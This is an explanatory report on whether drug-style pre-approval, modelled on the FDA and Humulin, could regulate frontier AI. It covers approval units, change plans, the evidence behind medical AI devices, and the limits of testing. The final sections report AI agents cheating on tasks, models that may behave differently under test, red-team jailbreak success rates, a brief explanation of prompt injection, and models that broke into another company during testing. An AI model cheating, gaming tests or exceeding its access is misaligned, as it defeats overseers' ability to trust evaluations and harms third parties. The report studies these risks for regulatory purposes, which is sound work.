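Carpenter and Ezell explicitly make no judgement about whether the benefits of approval outweigh its drawbacks, even for drugs. They question whether it would work for AI. An approval regime could meet every other condition and still be a mistake if it kept out too many useful systems, which is the libertarian critics' main objection.

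#### Seeing development and withholding release

Lilly could hardly have sold Humulin in secret, because it was a well-known company that needed a factory, raw materials, trial volunteers and doctors willing to prescribe the drug. Insurers also help enforce drug law, since they generally won't pay for unapproved medicines. Even so, the first trial, in London, was outside the FDA's control.

Carpenter and Ezell's other main doubt is whether regulators could enforce approval rules for frontier AI. They see some grounds for optimism, because training a frontier model takes so much computing power that data centre owners might notice it, and only a few companies can afford it. But cheaper methods could let smaller groups catch up, and developers could move to countries with weaker rules. Regulators also have far less practice monitoring AI firms than monitoring banks, for which American government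 agencies employed more than 60,000 examiners in 2022.

These doubts are connected. If a regulator can't tell when an altered model is a new product, it can't easily tell whether someone is selling an unapproved one. And if a model can escape during testing, the power to block its sale offers less protection. But progress on one condition could help with others. For example, requiring developers to record their tests would make it easier to judge the tests and to see who is running them.

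### Whether the conditions could develop

Carpenter and Ezell leave open the possibility of approval regulation for AI. Drugs did not meet all the conditions at first either. The 1906 law gave regulators no veto over ordinary drugs, and modern trials developed together with the rules that required them. The process took most of a century. Carpenter and Ezell suggest that regulators could learn from lighter AI rules, such as reporting requirements, how to define a model and which tests are informative before they have a veto.

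Supporters of approval regulation also have an answer to the fear that countries will compete by weakening their rules. European drug regulators once accepted weaker evidence than the FDA did, but they later moved towards its standards, and many observers now consider them stricter. This precedent is encouraging, but drug companies had to produce the evidence anyway because they wanted to sell in America. A country that wants powerful AI for its army or its own economy may not care whether an American regulator would approve it.

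A more serious weakness of the gradual approach, which Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge, is that the worst harms from AI might be hard to recover from. Disasters such as the 1937 poisonings were terrible, but Congress could still learn from them and make drug law stricter. Hinton guesses that AI may become much more dangerous in as little as a year or two. Nobody can be confident of such a date, but if he is even roughly right, regulators will not have decades to develop their tests.

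## Which AI product would be approved, and what happens when it changes

If regulators had to approve AI systems before release, they would first have to decide what each approval covered. A drug approval mostly covers the molecule. A chatbot combines a trained model, the developer's instructions to it, filters that block some requests and answers, and often tools such as web search. The developer can change any of these overnight.

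### What an approval could cover

The narrowest option is to approve only the weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how a model responds. Approval would mean that the regulator had seen tests of the exact file containing those weights. A computer can quickly check whether another file is identical to the approved one. But approval would not cover the instructions, filters and tools used with the model, which differ from one product to the next.

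A regulator could instead approve the whole system: the model, its safeguards and its tools. The evidence would then come from something close to what people use, but it would stop applying if a customer added a tool, or if someone obtained the weights and ran them without the safeguards.

Approving a particular version would tie the evidence most closely to the product. If version 3.1 were approved, version 3.2 would need a new application. But if users found a way to get dangerous advice out of version 3.1, the developer would have to leave the fault in place while the regulator reviewed the repair, unless the rules made an exception for urgent fixes.

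By approving a use, a regulator would be vouching that the system does one job acceptably for a particular group of people. But a general-purpose model has many uses, and people invent new ones without telling the regulator. Nobody would apply for approval to help design a weapon, so the regulator might never examine the most dangerous uses.

Licensing the developer would cover all its products and updates at once. It would provide assurance that the developer had competent staff and sound procedures, but not that any given model was safe. It would also do little about customers who alter the model afterwards.

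Some proposals combine these units. *Certified Safe* (2024) adapts the US Federal Aviation Administration's process for certifying types of aircraft. A developer would need permission to train any model that used more than a set amount of computation. During training, the regulator would list its requirements for release and the developer would plan an experiment to meet each one. A model that passed would receive a "deployment card" with legal conditions on its release. The card has the advantage that it could cover safeguards and tools as well as weights, but it could cover only changes that somebody had anticipated. *Certified Safe* also acknowledges that the amount of computation may be a poor way to filter out safe models.

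### Why matching the weights is not enough

Checking that two AI models have the same weights is much easier than checking that Lilly's bacterial product matched human insulin, but a match is less useful for predicting behavior. Once chemists knew that Lilly's product was insulin, doctors knew roughly what it would do. Two copies of a model with the same weights may behave very differently because their behavior depends heavily on their instructions and tools.

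Suppose a railway instructs a model to answer questions about tickets, while a debt collector instructs the same model to recover money and connects it to an email account. Both products use the same model file, but only the debt collector's can email someone a threat. Even a single product can answer similar questions differently. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) lists this among the features that the FDA thinks may set generative AI, which produces text or other content, apart from earlier medical software.

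A chemist who knows a molecule's structure can often reasonably guess what it will bind to in the body. Researchers have had some success in working out what happens inside AI models, but nobody can inspect a frontier model's weights and predict how the model will behave in a hospital.

Drugs and AI models differ here in degree. Drugs also have effects that chemists don't expect, and a dose of insulin that keeps one person alive could kill another. A drug's label deals with this by specifying the dose and the patients. A label for a general-purpose model would need to specify far more, including the model's instructions, tools and users, and how much people check its output.

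### From chat assistant to hospital

A regulator could approve a general-purpose model as a chat assistant after testers have tried to extract dangerous advice from it, checked its factual answers and observed a few thousand people using it. The assistant can only write text, and a person decides what to do with the text.

The developer then gives the assistant web access, so that it can read pages and fill in forms. The weights are the same, and the tests of its general knowledge probably still hold, but the original evidence doesn't cover the new risks. Strangers may hide instructions in the pages it reads to hijack it, an attack known as prompt injection. The assistant can also act, and a user who could ignore bad advice about a medicine may not notice that it has ordered the wrong one. The tests for dangerous advice may be out of date as well, since the assistant can now look up things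 it didn't know.

Next, a medical software company fine-tunes the model on its own patient records. This changes the weights, so a regulator that had approved the weights would have to treat the result as a new product. Fine-tuning might make the model better at medicine, but it might also make it less likely to refuse a dangerous request or admit uncertainty. The old tests can't show whether that happened, because they were done before the fine-tuning. The company could repeat them, but Carpenter and Ezell warn that firms that deploy other people's models may lack the expertise, money and inside information to test them as thoroughly as the original developer.

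Finally, a hospital gives the fine-tuned assistant to its doctors, who ask it how to adjust patients' insulin. The software hasn't changed, but the original evidence applies even less than before, because the questions, the people at risk and the harm a mistake can do are all different. If 1 answer in 200 contains a serious error, someone who asks an occasional question may never see one, but a hospital whose doctors ask 400 questions a day will get about two a day. The doctors will catch some of these errors, but a trial with ordinary chat users doesn't show how many. The first approval is now useful mainly as a guide to what to test next.

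A hospital might not know which model it is using. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* notes that companies update commercial models continuously and sometimes don't disclose a precise version. It advises researchers to record the dates of use and keep transcripts, so that their findings still make sense once the original model is no longer available.

It is also unclear who the sponsor should be if the hospital did the fine-tuning itself. Scott Gottlieb, a former FDA commissioner, wants Congress to write separate rules for AI that academic medical centres develop and use, according to RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*. He thinks such systems should neither be regulated as commercial devices nor left unregulated.

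### Approving changes in advance

Makers of medical AI already face a smaller version of this problem. Retraining could often improve their software, but a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness normally requires a new submission to the FDA. According to *AEGIS*, a paper on governing medical AI after sale, makers therefore generally lock their models after authorisation.

In December 2022 Congress created an alternative, the predetermined change control plan. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 21—Food and Drugs*, a maker can describe planned changes in its application and, if the FDA accepts the plan, make them later without applying again. The device must be safe and effective without those changes, so a maker can't win approval for a weak product by promising to improve it.

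The law also guards against gradual drift. Makers of many devices get them cleared by showing that they are substantially equivalent to an earlier device. The earlier device must be the version that the FDA cleared or approved. A version altered under a plan qualifies only after a later review of its own. Without this rule, each product could differ slightly from the last, and nobody would check how far the whole series had moved.

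The current advice to makers is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), issued that August. A plan should have three parts:

- The description of modifications lists specific changes. It also states whether people or software will make them, and whether every device will get the same update.
- The modification protocol sets out what data the maker will collect, how it will retrain the model, which tests the new version must pass, and how the maker will install the update.
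- The impact assessment covers the benefits and risks of each change, alone and in combination with the others.

The maker must then follow the plan exactly. Brown and Szewczyk (2025) warn in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that departing from it can make a device "adulterated" or "misbranded", and therefore illegal to sell.

The FDA illustrates the limits with invented examples. In one, hospital software sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The plan lets the maker retrain the software to reduce false alarms and install the new version if it still detects real emergencies about as well as the original. If the new version also turns out to predict instability before it starts, the maker needs a new submission to advertise that ability, because the plan had no method for testing predictions.

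The maker of a tool that helps doctors assess skin lesions can extend it to new smartphones whose cameras meet the plan's specifications, but it can't offer the tool directly to patients. Even a listed change falls outside the plan if the maker can't follow the agreed protocol, for instance because it has to judge the results against a different standard.

Update plans are still fairly uncommon. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* reports them for 28 of the 168 AI devices authorised in 2024 (about 17 per cent), and 15 of the 28 were in radiology. One maker used its plan to update Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a lung-scarring disease. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, the new version had to meet the original targets for detecting the disease and ruling it out, and do no worse than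 the previous version in subgroups of patients.

### Whether such plans could cover frontier models

Frontier developers would have good reason to want plans like these. The FDA took 167 days to review Humulin. A developer that updated its model every three weeks would replace it seven times in that time, so each approval would cover a model no longer in use. With a plan, the developer could run the agreed tests and release the update at once.

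The main obstacle is that the FDA wants a limited number of specific changes, each tied to a test. A new version of a frontier model may improve at many things at once, and its developer often discovers some of these improvements only after training. A single unplanned ability put the patient monitor outside its plan. Even narrower products face this difficulty. In *FDA Perspective*, a presentation on generative AI for mental health, Guerrieri (2025) asked how specific the planned changes could be "given the nature of the technology". The European Union is considering similar plans for medical devices, and *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation and its implications* objects that makers of innovative AI often can't foresee their changes when they apply.

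A company that builds on someone else's model has even less control. *From task-specific networks to foundation models in diabetes care* observes that a change plan assumes a documented process for training and updating the model, which developers of closed models often don't disclose. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps device makers through FDA review, suggested repeating a performance test every night to catch unannounced changes. This would probably detect a large drop in a tested ability, but not a new fault that the test doesn't cover.

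Small risks also add up when a product changes often. Suppose each update has a 2 per cent chance of introducing a serious fault that the planned tests miss. If the product is updated every three weeks, or about 17 times a year, the chance of at least one such fault within the year is 1 − 0.98¹⁷, or 29 per cent.

A plan could still cover some updates to a frontier model, such as repairs to known flaws, stronger filters, and cheaper versions meant to behave the same way. The developer should compare each new version with the one the regulator originally approved, as in the FDA's patient monitor example. If it compared each version only with the one before, losses of one percentage point per update could add up to 17 points in a year without any update failing. The changes most likely to matter, which are new tools, new uses and major retraining, would need a fresh review.

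### Uses, developers or measured change

Regulators could avoid much of this trouble by approving specific uses of a model rather than the model itself. The FDA leans this way in a discussion paper from August 2026, which sets no policy. The agency would evaluate the product that people use, "not the foundation model standing alone", as quoted in Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026). A foundation model is a general-purpose model on which others build products. The risk would depend on how strongly the software directs or takes action and how much harm a wrong answer could do, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper* (2026). Advice on a cream for poison ivy would rank low, while advice on adjusting insulin would rank high.

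This approach works well for the hospital, because the maker would have to show how the assistant performs on questions like the ones doctors ask. The approach is easiest to apply when the product's design keeps its use narrow. For example, in December 2025 the FDA cleared UpDoc, which Innolitics describes as a conversational system with a fixed protocol inside. According to RAPS, the FDA's Aldo Badano told an advisory committee that even the intended use of a more open-ended assistant is hard to define. The discussion paper proposes testing whether a product stays within its purpose when users try to push it outside.

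When a regulator approves only particular uses of a model, the model itself remains unapproved. The FDA has suggested that model developers could voluntarily file confidential information for device makers to cite, but Applied Clinical Trials (2026) reports that such a filing would not authorise the model for any use. This approach is reasonable for a medical regulator, but it does not address the risk that someone will steal the model's weights or use a general chatbot to plan an attack.

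Approving the developer's process would suit rapid updates better, though a careful company can still produce a dangerous model. Change control plans already do this in part, since the FDA reviews the maker's methods in advance and then relies on the maker to apply them. Extending that trust to everything a frontier developer does would be a much bigger step. In 2024, Carpenter and Ezell described these companies' record-keeping as inconsistent and incomplete, so a regulator would first have to decide which records it needed.

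A third possibility is to require a new review only when a measured change is large enough. China's medical device regulator does something like this. According to *Understanding AI risks from its characteristics and NMPA regulation perspectives*, a change to the algorithm normally needs review, while retraining on new data needs it only if the difference in performance from the last registered version is statistically significant. The EU AI Act is vaguer. It requires a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification" unless the provider defined the change in advance, and *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the Act doesn't specify how detailed that definition must be.

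The Chinese rule is clearer, but statistical significance is a poor measure of importance because it depends on the number of cases. Suppose a maker tests the old and new versions on separate sets of 200 patients with a disease, and detection falls from 90 to 85 per cent. This fall is not significant by the usual test, so the worse version needs no review. With 20,000 patients in each set, a fall from 90 to 89.3 per cent would be significant. A better rule would specify how large a change matters and require enough test cases to detect a change of that size.

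For frontier models, a regulator could apply such a rule to a few dangerous abilities, such as designing pathogens or breaking into computers. An update that only improved a model's poetry would need no new review. But the rule would miss dangerous abilities that nobody had thought to measure, and it would miss a model that had become more likely to help with an attack without becoming more capable. It would also have to cover the model together with its tools, since web access can make a system more capable without any change to the weights.

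## The evidence behind FDA-authorised AI medical devices

The FDA already decides whether companies may sell medical AI, so its record is a good test of whether a regulator will demand evidence about real outcomes. By 5 December 2025 the agency had authorised 1,357 AI devices, most of them software that helps doctors read scans. Very few went through anything like the Humulin trials, mainly because American law requires less evidence for most devices than for drugs.

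### Three routes to the market

The law sorts medical devices into three classes by risk. Elastic bandages are in class I, most AI software is in class II, and pacemakers are in class III. The FDA review route for a device depends largely on its class and on whether a similar product is already on sale.

The usual route is 510(k) clearance, named after a section of the 1938 Act. The maker must show that its product is "substantially equivalent" to a device already on the market, known as the predicate. Broadly, the two must have the same intended use, and any new technology must not make the product less safe or effective. The maker normally submits performance tests, but it can often avoid a prospective trial, which follows patients from the start of the study. Many makers instead run a retrospective study, testing the software on old scans with known diagnoses.

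De Novo classification is for new kinds of device that pose a low or moderate risk and have no suitable predicate. The maker has to show that the device itself is safe and effective. If the FDA agrees, later products can use the device as their predicate.

Premarket approval, the route for high-risk devices, is the closest of the three routes to an NDA. Before selling a device, the maker must supply clinical evidence that it is safe and effective. Strictly speaking, only these devices are "FDA-approved", while 510(k) devices are "cleared".

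The FDA authorises almost all AI medical devices through 510(k), its easiest route. Of the 691 it had listed by the end of 2023, 668 (96.7 per cent) came through 510(k), 20 (2.9 per cent) through De Novo and 3 (0.4 per cent) through premarket approval, according to *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*.

The main worry about 510(k) is that the predicate may itself have reached the market by comparison with an older device, so a whole family of products can rest on very little clinical evidence. Most makers do some testing, so the physician Ashoo (2026) goes too far in *1,357 Devices Cleared, 3 Tested* by calling the route "equivalent to filing paperwork". *FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence Medical Devices in Orthopaedic Surgery* reports that 68.6 per cent of devices had a retrospective clinical analysis and 8.6 per cent a formal trial,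 while the other 22.8 per cent had no reported clinical testing and relied on their similarity to the predicate. Across medicine, Hayes (2025), in *Study*, reports that clinical performance studies were available for 505 of 903 AI devices when the FDA cleared them.

### Three devices out of 1,357

Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues published the largest count of trials, *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, in *PLOS Digital Health* in August 2026. They could link only 34 of the 1,357 devices (2.5 per cent) to a registered prospective trial. Twelve had results posted on the trial registry, and twelve had a peer-reviewed publication. Only three (0.2 per cent) had a trial that mainly measured an outcome such as death, serious illness or readmission to hospital.

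Of the other 31 trials, 28 mainly measured diagnostic accuracy or another surrogate, and three measured a process, such as how efficiently staff worked. Most of the 34 trials were small. Nine enrolled fewer than 100 people, and only nine enrolled more than 500. Nine reported results for any subgroup, usually by sex or age. None reported results by language, although trials often excluded people who didn't speak English. Companies sponsored 32 of the 34.

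The total may even be slightly generous. Abulibdeh and colleagues describe the trials as prospective, but their own breakdown lists four as retrospective.

The overall figure is as low as one in forty largely because of radiology, which accounts for 1,059 of the devices but only three of the trials. In the other specialties, 31 of 298 devices had a registered trial, or about one in ten, which is still low.

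### What the search could have missed

The researchers first used a program to search PubMed, a database of medical papers, for the names of devices and makers alongside words such as "mortality" and "readmission". A second program collected trial registration numbers from the FDA's published summaries for 510(k) devices. The researchers then searched PubMed for papers that cited those numbers, and reviewers extracted the details of each trial by hand.

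This method could miss a good deal of evidence. A summary written at clearance can't cite trials planned later, and it may omit trials that have already finished. Some summaries were not available in full. The second step also seems to have skipped the documents for De Novo and premarket approval devices, which are the most likely to have had trials. Unregistered studies and confidential company studies weren't counted. The classification used each trial's primary endpoint, so the final three excluded any trial that recorded deaths only as a secondary outcome.

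Other counts suggest that the search did miss trials. MedTech Dive reported on an earlier study that found 148 AI devices with prospective validation, 22 of them in randomised trials. That study used a broader definition of "prospective" that didn't depend on a registration number. *The Clinical Trial Pipeline Reveals the Next Wave of Artificial Intelligence* (Rokach, 2026) used language models to search the same American registry and found 8,532 trials involving AI. Academic or non-profit institutions sponsored 83 per cent of them, whereas companies sponsored 94 per cent of the 34 trials in the PLOS study. The PLOS study searched through companies' FDA documents, so it probably missed university trials of products already on sale.

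The figures 8,532 and 34 are not directly comparable, though. Many of the trials Rokach counted concern systems that nobody has submitted to the FDA, and 59 per cent were still testing algorithms on old data or running them silently, without affecting anyone's care.

The main finding holds despite these problems. Even if the search had missed nine in ten outcome trials, the true number would be about 30, or 2 per cent of the devices. The study can't show whether AI devices are worse tested than other devices, because it had no comparison group. It also relied on public records, so the FDA may have seen company studies that aren't public, but doctors and hospitals can't use those when deciding whether to buy a product.

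### Why accuracy is not benefit

Diabetes can damage the retina, and early treatment can save a patient's sight. Suppose software examines eye photographs from 1,000 diabetic patients, 50 of whom need treatment. It correctly flags 45 of the 50 and wrongly flags 95 of the other 950. It is right for 90% of patients in each group, which would look respectable in an accuracy study.

Suppose that 60 per cent of the flagged patients who need treatment see a specialist, and that treatment saves the sight of one in three of those. In a clinic where nobody had been examining the photographs, the software finds 45 patients who need treatment, 27 see a specialist and treatment saves the sight of nine. In a second clinic, doctors were already finding 40 of the 45, so the software adds only five patients, of whom three see a specialist and one has their sight saved. The 95 false alarms also take up specialists'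 appointments, so other patients wait longer. If one of them loses their sight as a result, the second clinic has no net gain.

The software is equally accurate in both clinics, but its benefit depends on what the doctors did before, whether patients turn up and whether the treatment works. A study of stored photographs measures none of these.

Accuracy may also fall when software moves to a new hospital. Ashoo describes a University of Michigan study of nearly 28,000 patients, which tested a model that the software company Epic had built to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. More than half of American hospitals used it. The model missed two-thirds of sepsis cases while raising alerts on 18 per cent of all patients, much worse than the results Epic had published. The study is a good reason not to trust a vendor's figures. It is poor evidence against the FDA, though,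 because Ashoo's claim that the agency cleared the model is doubtful. So is the same claim by Abulibdeh and colleagues about IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments.

### The case for accuracy studies

Many AI devices perform limited tasks, such as measuring a heart chamber or moving an urgent scan to the top of a radiologist's list, and a doctor still looks at the scan and decides what to do. The maker can reasonably claim only that the measurement is right or that urgent scans move up. If doctors already know that treating a condition early helps, a better way of spotting it will probably help too. 2 Minute Medicine's *FDA-cleared AI devices rarely have patient outcome data* makes the related point that FDA authorisation and clinical validation "answer different questions".

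Outcome trials of such products would also have to be very large. Suppose 2 per cent of patients who have a certain scan die within a year, and better software would cut that to 1.8 per cent. Investigators would need about 73,000 patients in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference with the usual statistical test. The maker might replace the software several times before the trial finished.

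Humulin partly supports this defence. Abulibdeh and colleagues write that drugs need "proof of clinical impact", but the Humulin trials measured blood sugar, insulin doses and antibodies. Most of these would probably count as surrogates under the PLOS study's classification. Requiring a mortality trial for every device that reads scans would be stricter than the standard the FDA applied to the first recombinant drug.

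Even so, Lilly tested its insulin in patients and compared it with the existing treatment. A trial of an AI device could make a similar comparison without counting deaths, for instance by randomly giving some doctors the software and measuring how many patients get the right treatment. That would reveal the problem in the second clinic and need far fewer than 146,000 people.

It is hard to say how much of the gap the low-risk defence can excuse, because Abulibdeh and colleagues did not record each device's risk class, how independently it acted or how closely doctors supervised it. They cite an analysis of 950 AI devices in which 6 per cent were recalled, nearly half of those within a year of clearance. An American recall can be as minor as a software correction, so this figure is a poor measure of how many patients were harmed, though Ashoo takes it to mean that the devices caused enough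 harm for their makers to remove them.

The defence gets weaker as software does more by itself. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports using the FDA's two proposed measures of risk, a product's independence and the seriousness of its mistakes, to decide how much evidence a maker needs. This support is notable because the Chamber represents device makers and developers of foundation models. Others will disagree about the details. RAPS's *GenAI* reports that the FDA's discussion paper on generative AI drew more than 500 comments.

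### Why makers stop at accuracy

A company that has clearance has little financial reason to run an outcome trial. According to Abulibdeh and colleagues, insurers cover cleared devices whether or not anyone has shown that patients benefit, and investors value a start-up mainly on milestones such as clearance. A trial is expensive and might show that the product doesn't help. This fits Carpenter and Ezell's argument that firms do about as much testing as a regulator requires.

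Abulibdeh and colleagues propose requirements that increase in stages. Before clearance, a manufacturer would test its software on existing, varied data and describe the patients included. Around the time of clearance, it would run a prospective study of at least 500 patients in routine clinical practice. After clearance, it would run a multicentre trial with at least 2,000 patients and measure outcomes that matter to patients.

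These critics' demand is milder than the title of their study suggests, because they would let a device go on sale before anyone had proved that it helped patients. The last trial they propose would also be too small for many products. With 2,000 patients split into two equal groups, it would have a good chance of detecting a fall in deaths from 10 to 6.5 per cent, but few diagnostic aids could produce an effect that large.

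### The FDA's TEMPO pilot

In 2026 the FDA went further and began letting some devices reach patients before it had ruled on them, through its Technology-Enabled Meaningful Patient Outcomes (TEMPO) pilot. The FDA's *TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* describes the pilot as open to digital health devices generally, although news coverage has presented it as a route for generative AI. At least one of the first participants relies on a conversational AI system.

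A maker in the pilot asks for "enforcement discretion", meaning that the FDA agrees not to enforce a rule that remains in place. The agency may do this for its requirements on marketing authorisation, investigational devices, informed consent and ethics review. The maker can then offer its product through a Medicare payment scheme for conditions such as diabetes, high blood pressure, chronic pain and depression. Clinicians must supervise the treatment, and the FDA excludes devices that could pose a serious risk.

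Before a device enters the TEMPO pilot, the FDA may ask for data showing that it is adequately safe, works as designed and can reasonably be expected to help patients. Published papers and a summary of unpublished results could supply this. The maker also describes how it will limit risks, collect data and report problems, perhaps every six months. It proposes its own performance goals, a statistical plan and a date for its marketing application. TEMPO postpones that application and the fuller evidence needed to support it. The law firm ArentFox Schiff's *Staying on TEMPO* notes that the FDA has not specified how much evidence a maker needs to enter the pilot.

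The FDA expects to take up to about ten companies in each of four clinical areas. Dexcom was the first to join, according to *FDA names Dexcom as first participant in digital health pilot* (Reuter, 2026). *4 companies sign on to FDA's digital device pilot* (Becker's Behavioral Health) reports that three more had joined by 21 August. Cadence Solutions has a tool that helps clinicians adjust blood pressure medication, and SonderMind is making an app for people with moderate depression or anxiety. Limbic's Unpacked uses an AI voice agent to deliver cognitive behavioural therapy to Medicare patients with significant depression or anxiety.

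Like an IND, TEMPO lets people use an unauthorised product while the sponsor gathers evidence. But an IND covers a trial, in which volunteers normally give informed consent and an ethics board reviews the plan. TEMPO covers paid care, and the FDA may waive both protections.

The pilot's data may also be hard to interpret. The FDA's list of useful information includes performance goals but does not mention a control group. Depression often eases within a few months anyway, so if half of Limbic's patients improve, it will be hard to tell how much the voice agent helped.

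Yesil Science's *FDA bypasses authorization for generative AI devices* (2026) reports critics' complaint that companies in the pilot largely define their own safety limits. The FDA's description partly supports them, since each company drafts its own plan, but the agency chooses whom to admit and can decline a weak plan. Excluding serious risks is also a safeguard, but it is hard to apply to an AI therapist because a patient with significant depression may say something that requires an urgent and correct response. MedTech Dive reports that patient groups have asked the FDA for broader oversight of generative AI in mental health.

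### Learner plates in Britain

Britain also plans to release medical AI in stages, but with a form of authorisation from the start. Its drug and device regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), set up the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare in September 2025. A year later the Commission recommended "staged authorisations" for new AI models. The MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) compares these to the L-plates that learner drivers in Britain put on their cars.

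A new model would go into use under close supervision and tight limits, then receive fuller authorisation once evidence showed that it was safe and performed well. HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* adds that the first users could be healthcare providers that had shown they were ready for AI. They would apply extra risk controls and help gather the evidence for full authorisation. The Commission also wants monitoring to continue throughout a device's use.

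The MHRA's announcement sets no minimum evidence for the first stage. It is much clearer that the scheme postpones proof of safety and performance in ordinary care. Patient Safety Learning's *Judge advanced AI systems like doctors, says government review* describes a proposal that AI agents able to plan and carry out tasks with little supervision should show their ability over time before taking on more complex work, as health professionals do.

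The scheme will need supervision and an eventual test, as learner drivers have. A supervising doctor can catch mistakes if they have time to check every answer, but may miss them once they have come to trust the software. Unless the MHRA sets the standard for passing in advance, it may find it awkward to withdraw a mediocre product that hospitals already depend on.

The L-plate could bring some products more scrutiny than they get now. The Commission found that British makers declare many AI devices to be class I, the lowest risk, and that regulators and hospitals therefore know little about their risks and benefits. The government accepted all 44 of the Commission's recommendations on 6 October 2026, according to the MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations* (2026), but has yet to put most of them into practice. The Health Research Authority's *Government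 response to AI in healthcare recommendations published* (2026) reports that the MHRA has invited applications and that a new phase of AI Airlock, its testing programme, will focus on post-market surveillance.

### Models that hospitals build themselves

Some hospitals make their own AI models instead of buying them. In *JAMA Health Forum* in 2026, Scott Gottlieb, now at the American Enterprise Institute think tank, proposed a separate law for such models at academic medical centres. Three experts who spoke to RAPS supported the plan.

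There is a good argument for treating these centres differently. A hospital can test a model on the kind of patients it will treat, which a vendor selling to hundreds of hospitals can't do. Its records often show what happened to those patients afterwards, so it could run the outcome studies that vendors avoid. But the hospital would be checking its own work, and a single centre may have too few patients to find a rare harm. Even after 300 patients without a serious error, the true rate of serious errors could be 1 in 100. A separate law would therefore need to specify when an outsider must check the results, and whether a centre that shares its model with other hospitals counts as a vendor.

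### A veto without trials

Under a rule like 510(k), Lilly could have argued in 1982 that its insulin was substantially equivalent to pork insulin, and its laboratory results would have made a strong case. The FDA required a full NDA, so Lilly had to compare the two insulins in patients. Today the FDA lets companies sell most medical AI on the basis of a comparison with an earlier product, because the law on devices allows it. To produce trials like Humulin's for AI systems, the law would therefore have to require those trials and specify which systems need them, in addition to giving a regulator the power to block systems.

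## Whether tests before release can reveal an AI system's harms

A law could require AI developers to run trials as thorough as Humulin's, but the trials would do little good if they missed the main harms. They could miss a harm because nobody thought to look for it or because it is too rare to show up. The system may also behave differently during a test, or people may later use it in a setting so unlike the test that the results don't apply. These problems can all affect drug trials, but they are usually worse for AI.

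### What developers test

A capability test measures whether a system can do something, such as find a security flaw in software. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, has studied more than 30 frontier systems, including their abilities in cyberattacks, chemistry and biology, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. A high score is good evidence that a system has an ability, but a low score is weaker evidence that it doesn't, because a better prompt or extra tools might have raised the score.

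Other tests measure how a system tends to behave when nobody has told it to misbehave. The security company Gray Swan, for instance, counts how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios. In its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0 per cent of runs. Such a figure is informative if the scenarios resemble real work and the model responds to them as it would to real work.

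In adversarial testing, or red-teaming, people try to get past a system's safeguards. Gray Swan estimates that a single attempt to break the safeguards on chemical weapons has a 5.7 per cent chance of success against Gemini 4 Neon and a 1.4 per cent chance against OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. If attempts were independent, an attacker who keeps trying would have a 69 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts against Neon, and a 25 per cent chance against Astra. The true figures could be lower, since a trick that has failed once will probably fail again, or higher, since attackers learn from their failures. Drug trials have no real equivalent, because patients don't usually try to use their medicine to harm other people.

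### Harms that nobody thought to test for

Someone has to decide which harms these tests should look for. Carpenter and Ezell argue that drug regulators mostly know what to look for. Cancer drugs, for instance, harm the heart often enough that a subfield of oncology studies the problem. Even with biological products that might transmit an infection, specialists know many of the warning signs. The harms also tend to be common enough in trials to detect with ordinary statistics.

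Drug tests can miss harms that nobody checks for. Thalidomide's makers and most of its regulators did not look for birth defects, and the main Humulin trials did not measure whether patients could still feel their blood sugar falling. But doctors had long experience treating human bodies before either drug existed, and nobody has comparable experience with frontier models.

AI developers have lists of potential harms. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) includes chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control. The US government's voluntary framework for frontier models is narrower. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), it assesses cyber capabilities, so a model could do well under the framework even if no one had checked what it knows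 about pathogens.

These lists rely heavily on what people already fear. Carpenter and Ezell mention the writer Nassim Taleb's "Lucretius problem", the tendency to assume that the worst harm so far is the worst that can happen. They add that more capable models can cause harm in new ways, so even a complete list would go out of date.

Testers sometimes find harms they weren't looking for. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), for example, reports that OpenAI's models broke into another company, Hugging Face, during safety testing. Statisticians can also estimate how much remains to be found, using a method that I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing. Suppose testers watch people use a system in 10,000 varied sessions, and 20 kinds of failure turn up exactly once each. The chance that the next session will show a new kind is then roughly 20 in 10,000,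 or 0.2 per cent. At that rate, a billion sessions would include about two million with failures of kinds not seen in testing, if nobody learned anything along the way.

Testing before release can reveal an AI system's harms only if the test sessions resemble real use and the testers recognise failures. In 1982, investigators testing insulin would not have counted a loss of the warning symptoms of low blood sugar, because their forms did not list it.

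### Failures too rare to appear

Suppose testers know exactly what to look for, but the fault occurs only once in ten million uses. If they run 100,000 tests, the chance of seeing it at least once is

1 − (1 − 0.0000001)¹⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.01

or about 1 per cent. If people then use the system a billion times, the fault will occur about 100 times.

By the rule of three, 100,000 tests without a failure show only that the failure rate is probably below 3 in 100,000, which would still allow up to 30,000 failures in a billion uses. The developer would need 30 million tests without a failure to lower that limit to one in ten million.

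Drug regulators rarely have to worry about a reaction that affects one patient in ten million. About two million people were using Humulin by 1993, so such a reaction would probably have harmed none of them. The same odds can matter a great deal for a widely used AI system. If it gave a billion answers, about a hundred would be harmful, which would be a nuisance if they were bad recipes but could be a disaster if they gave competent help with a weapon.

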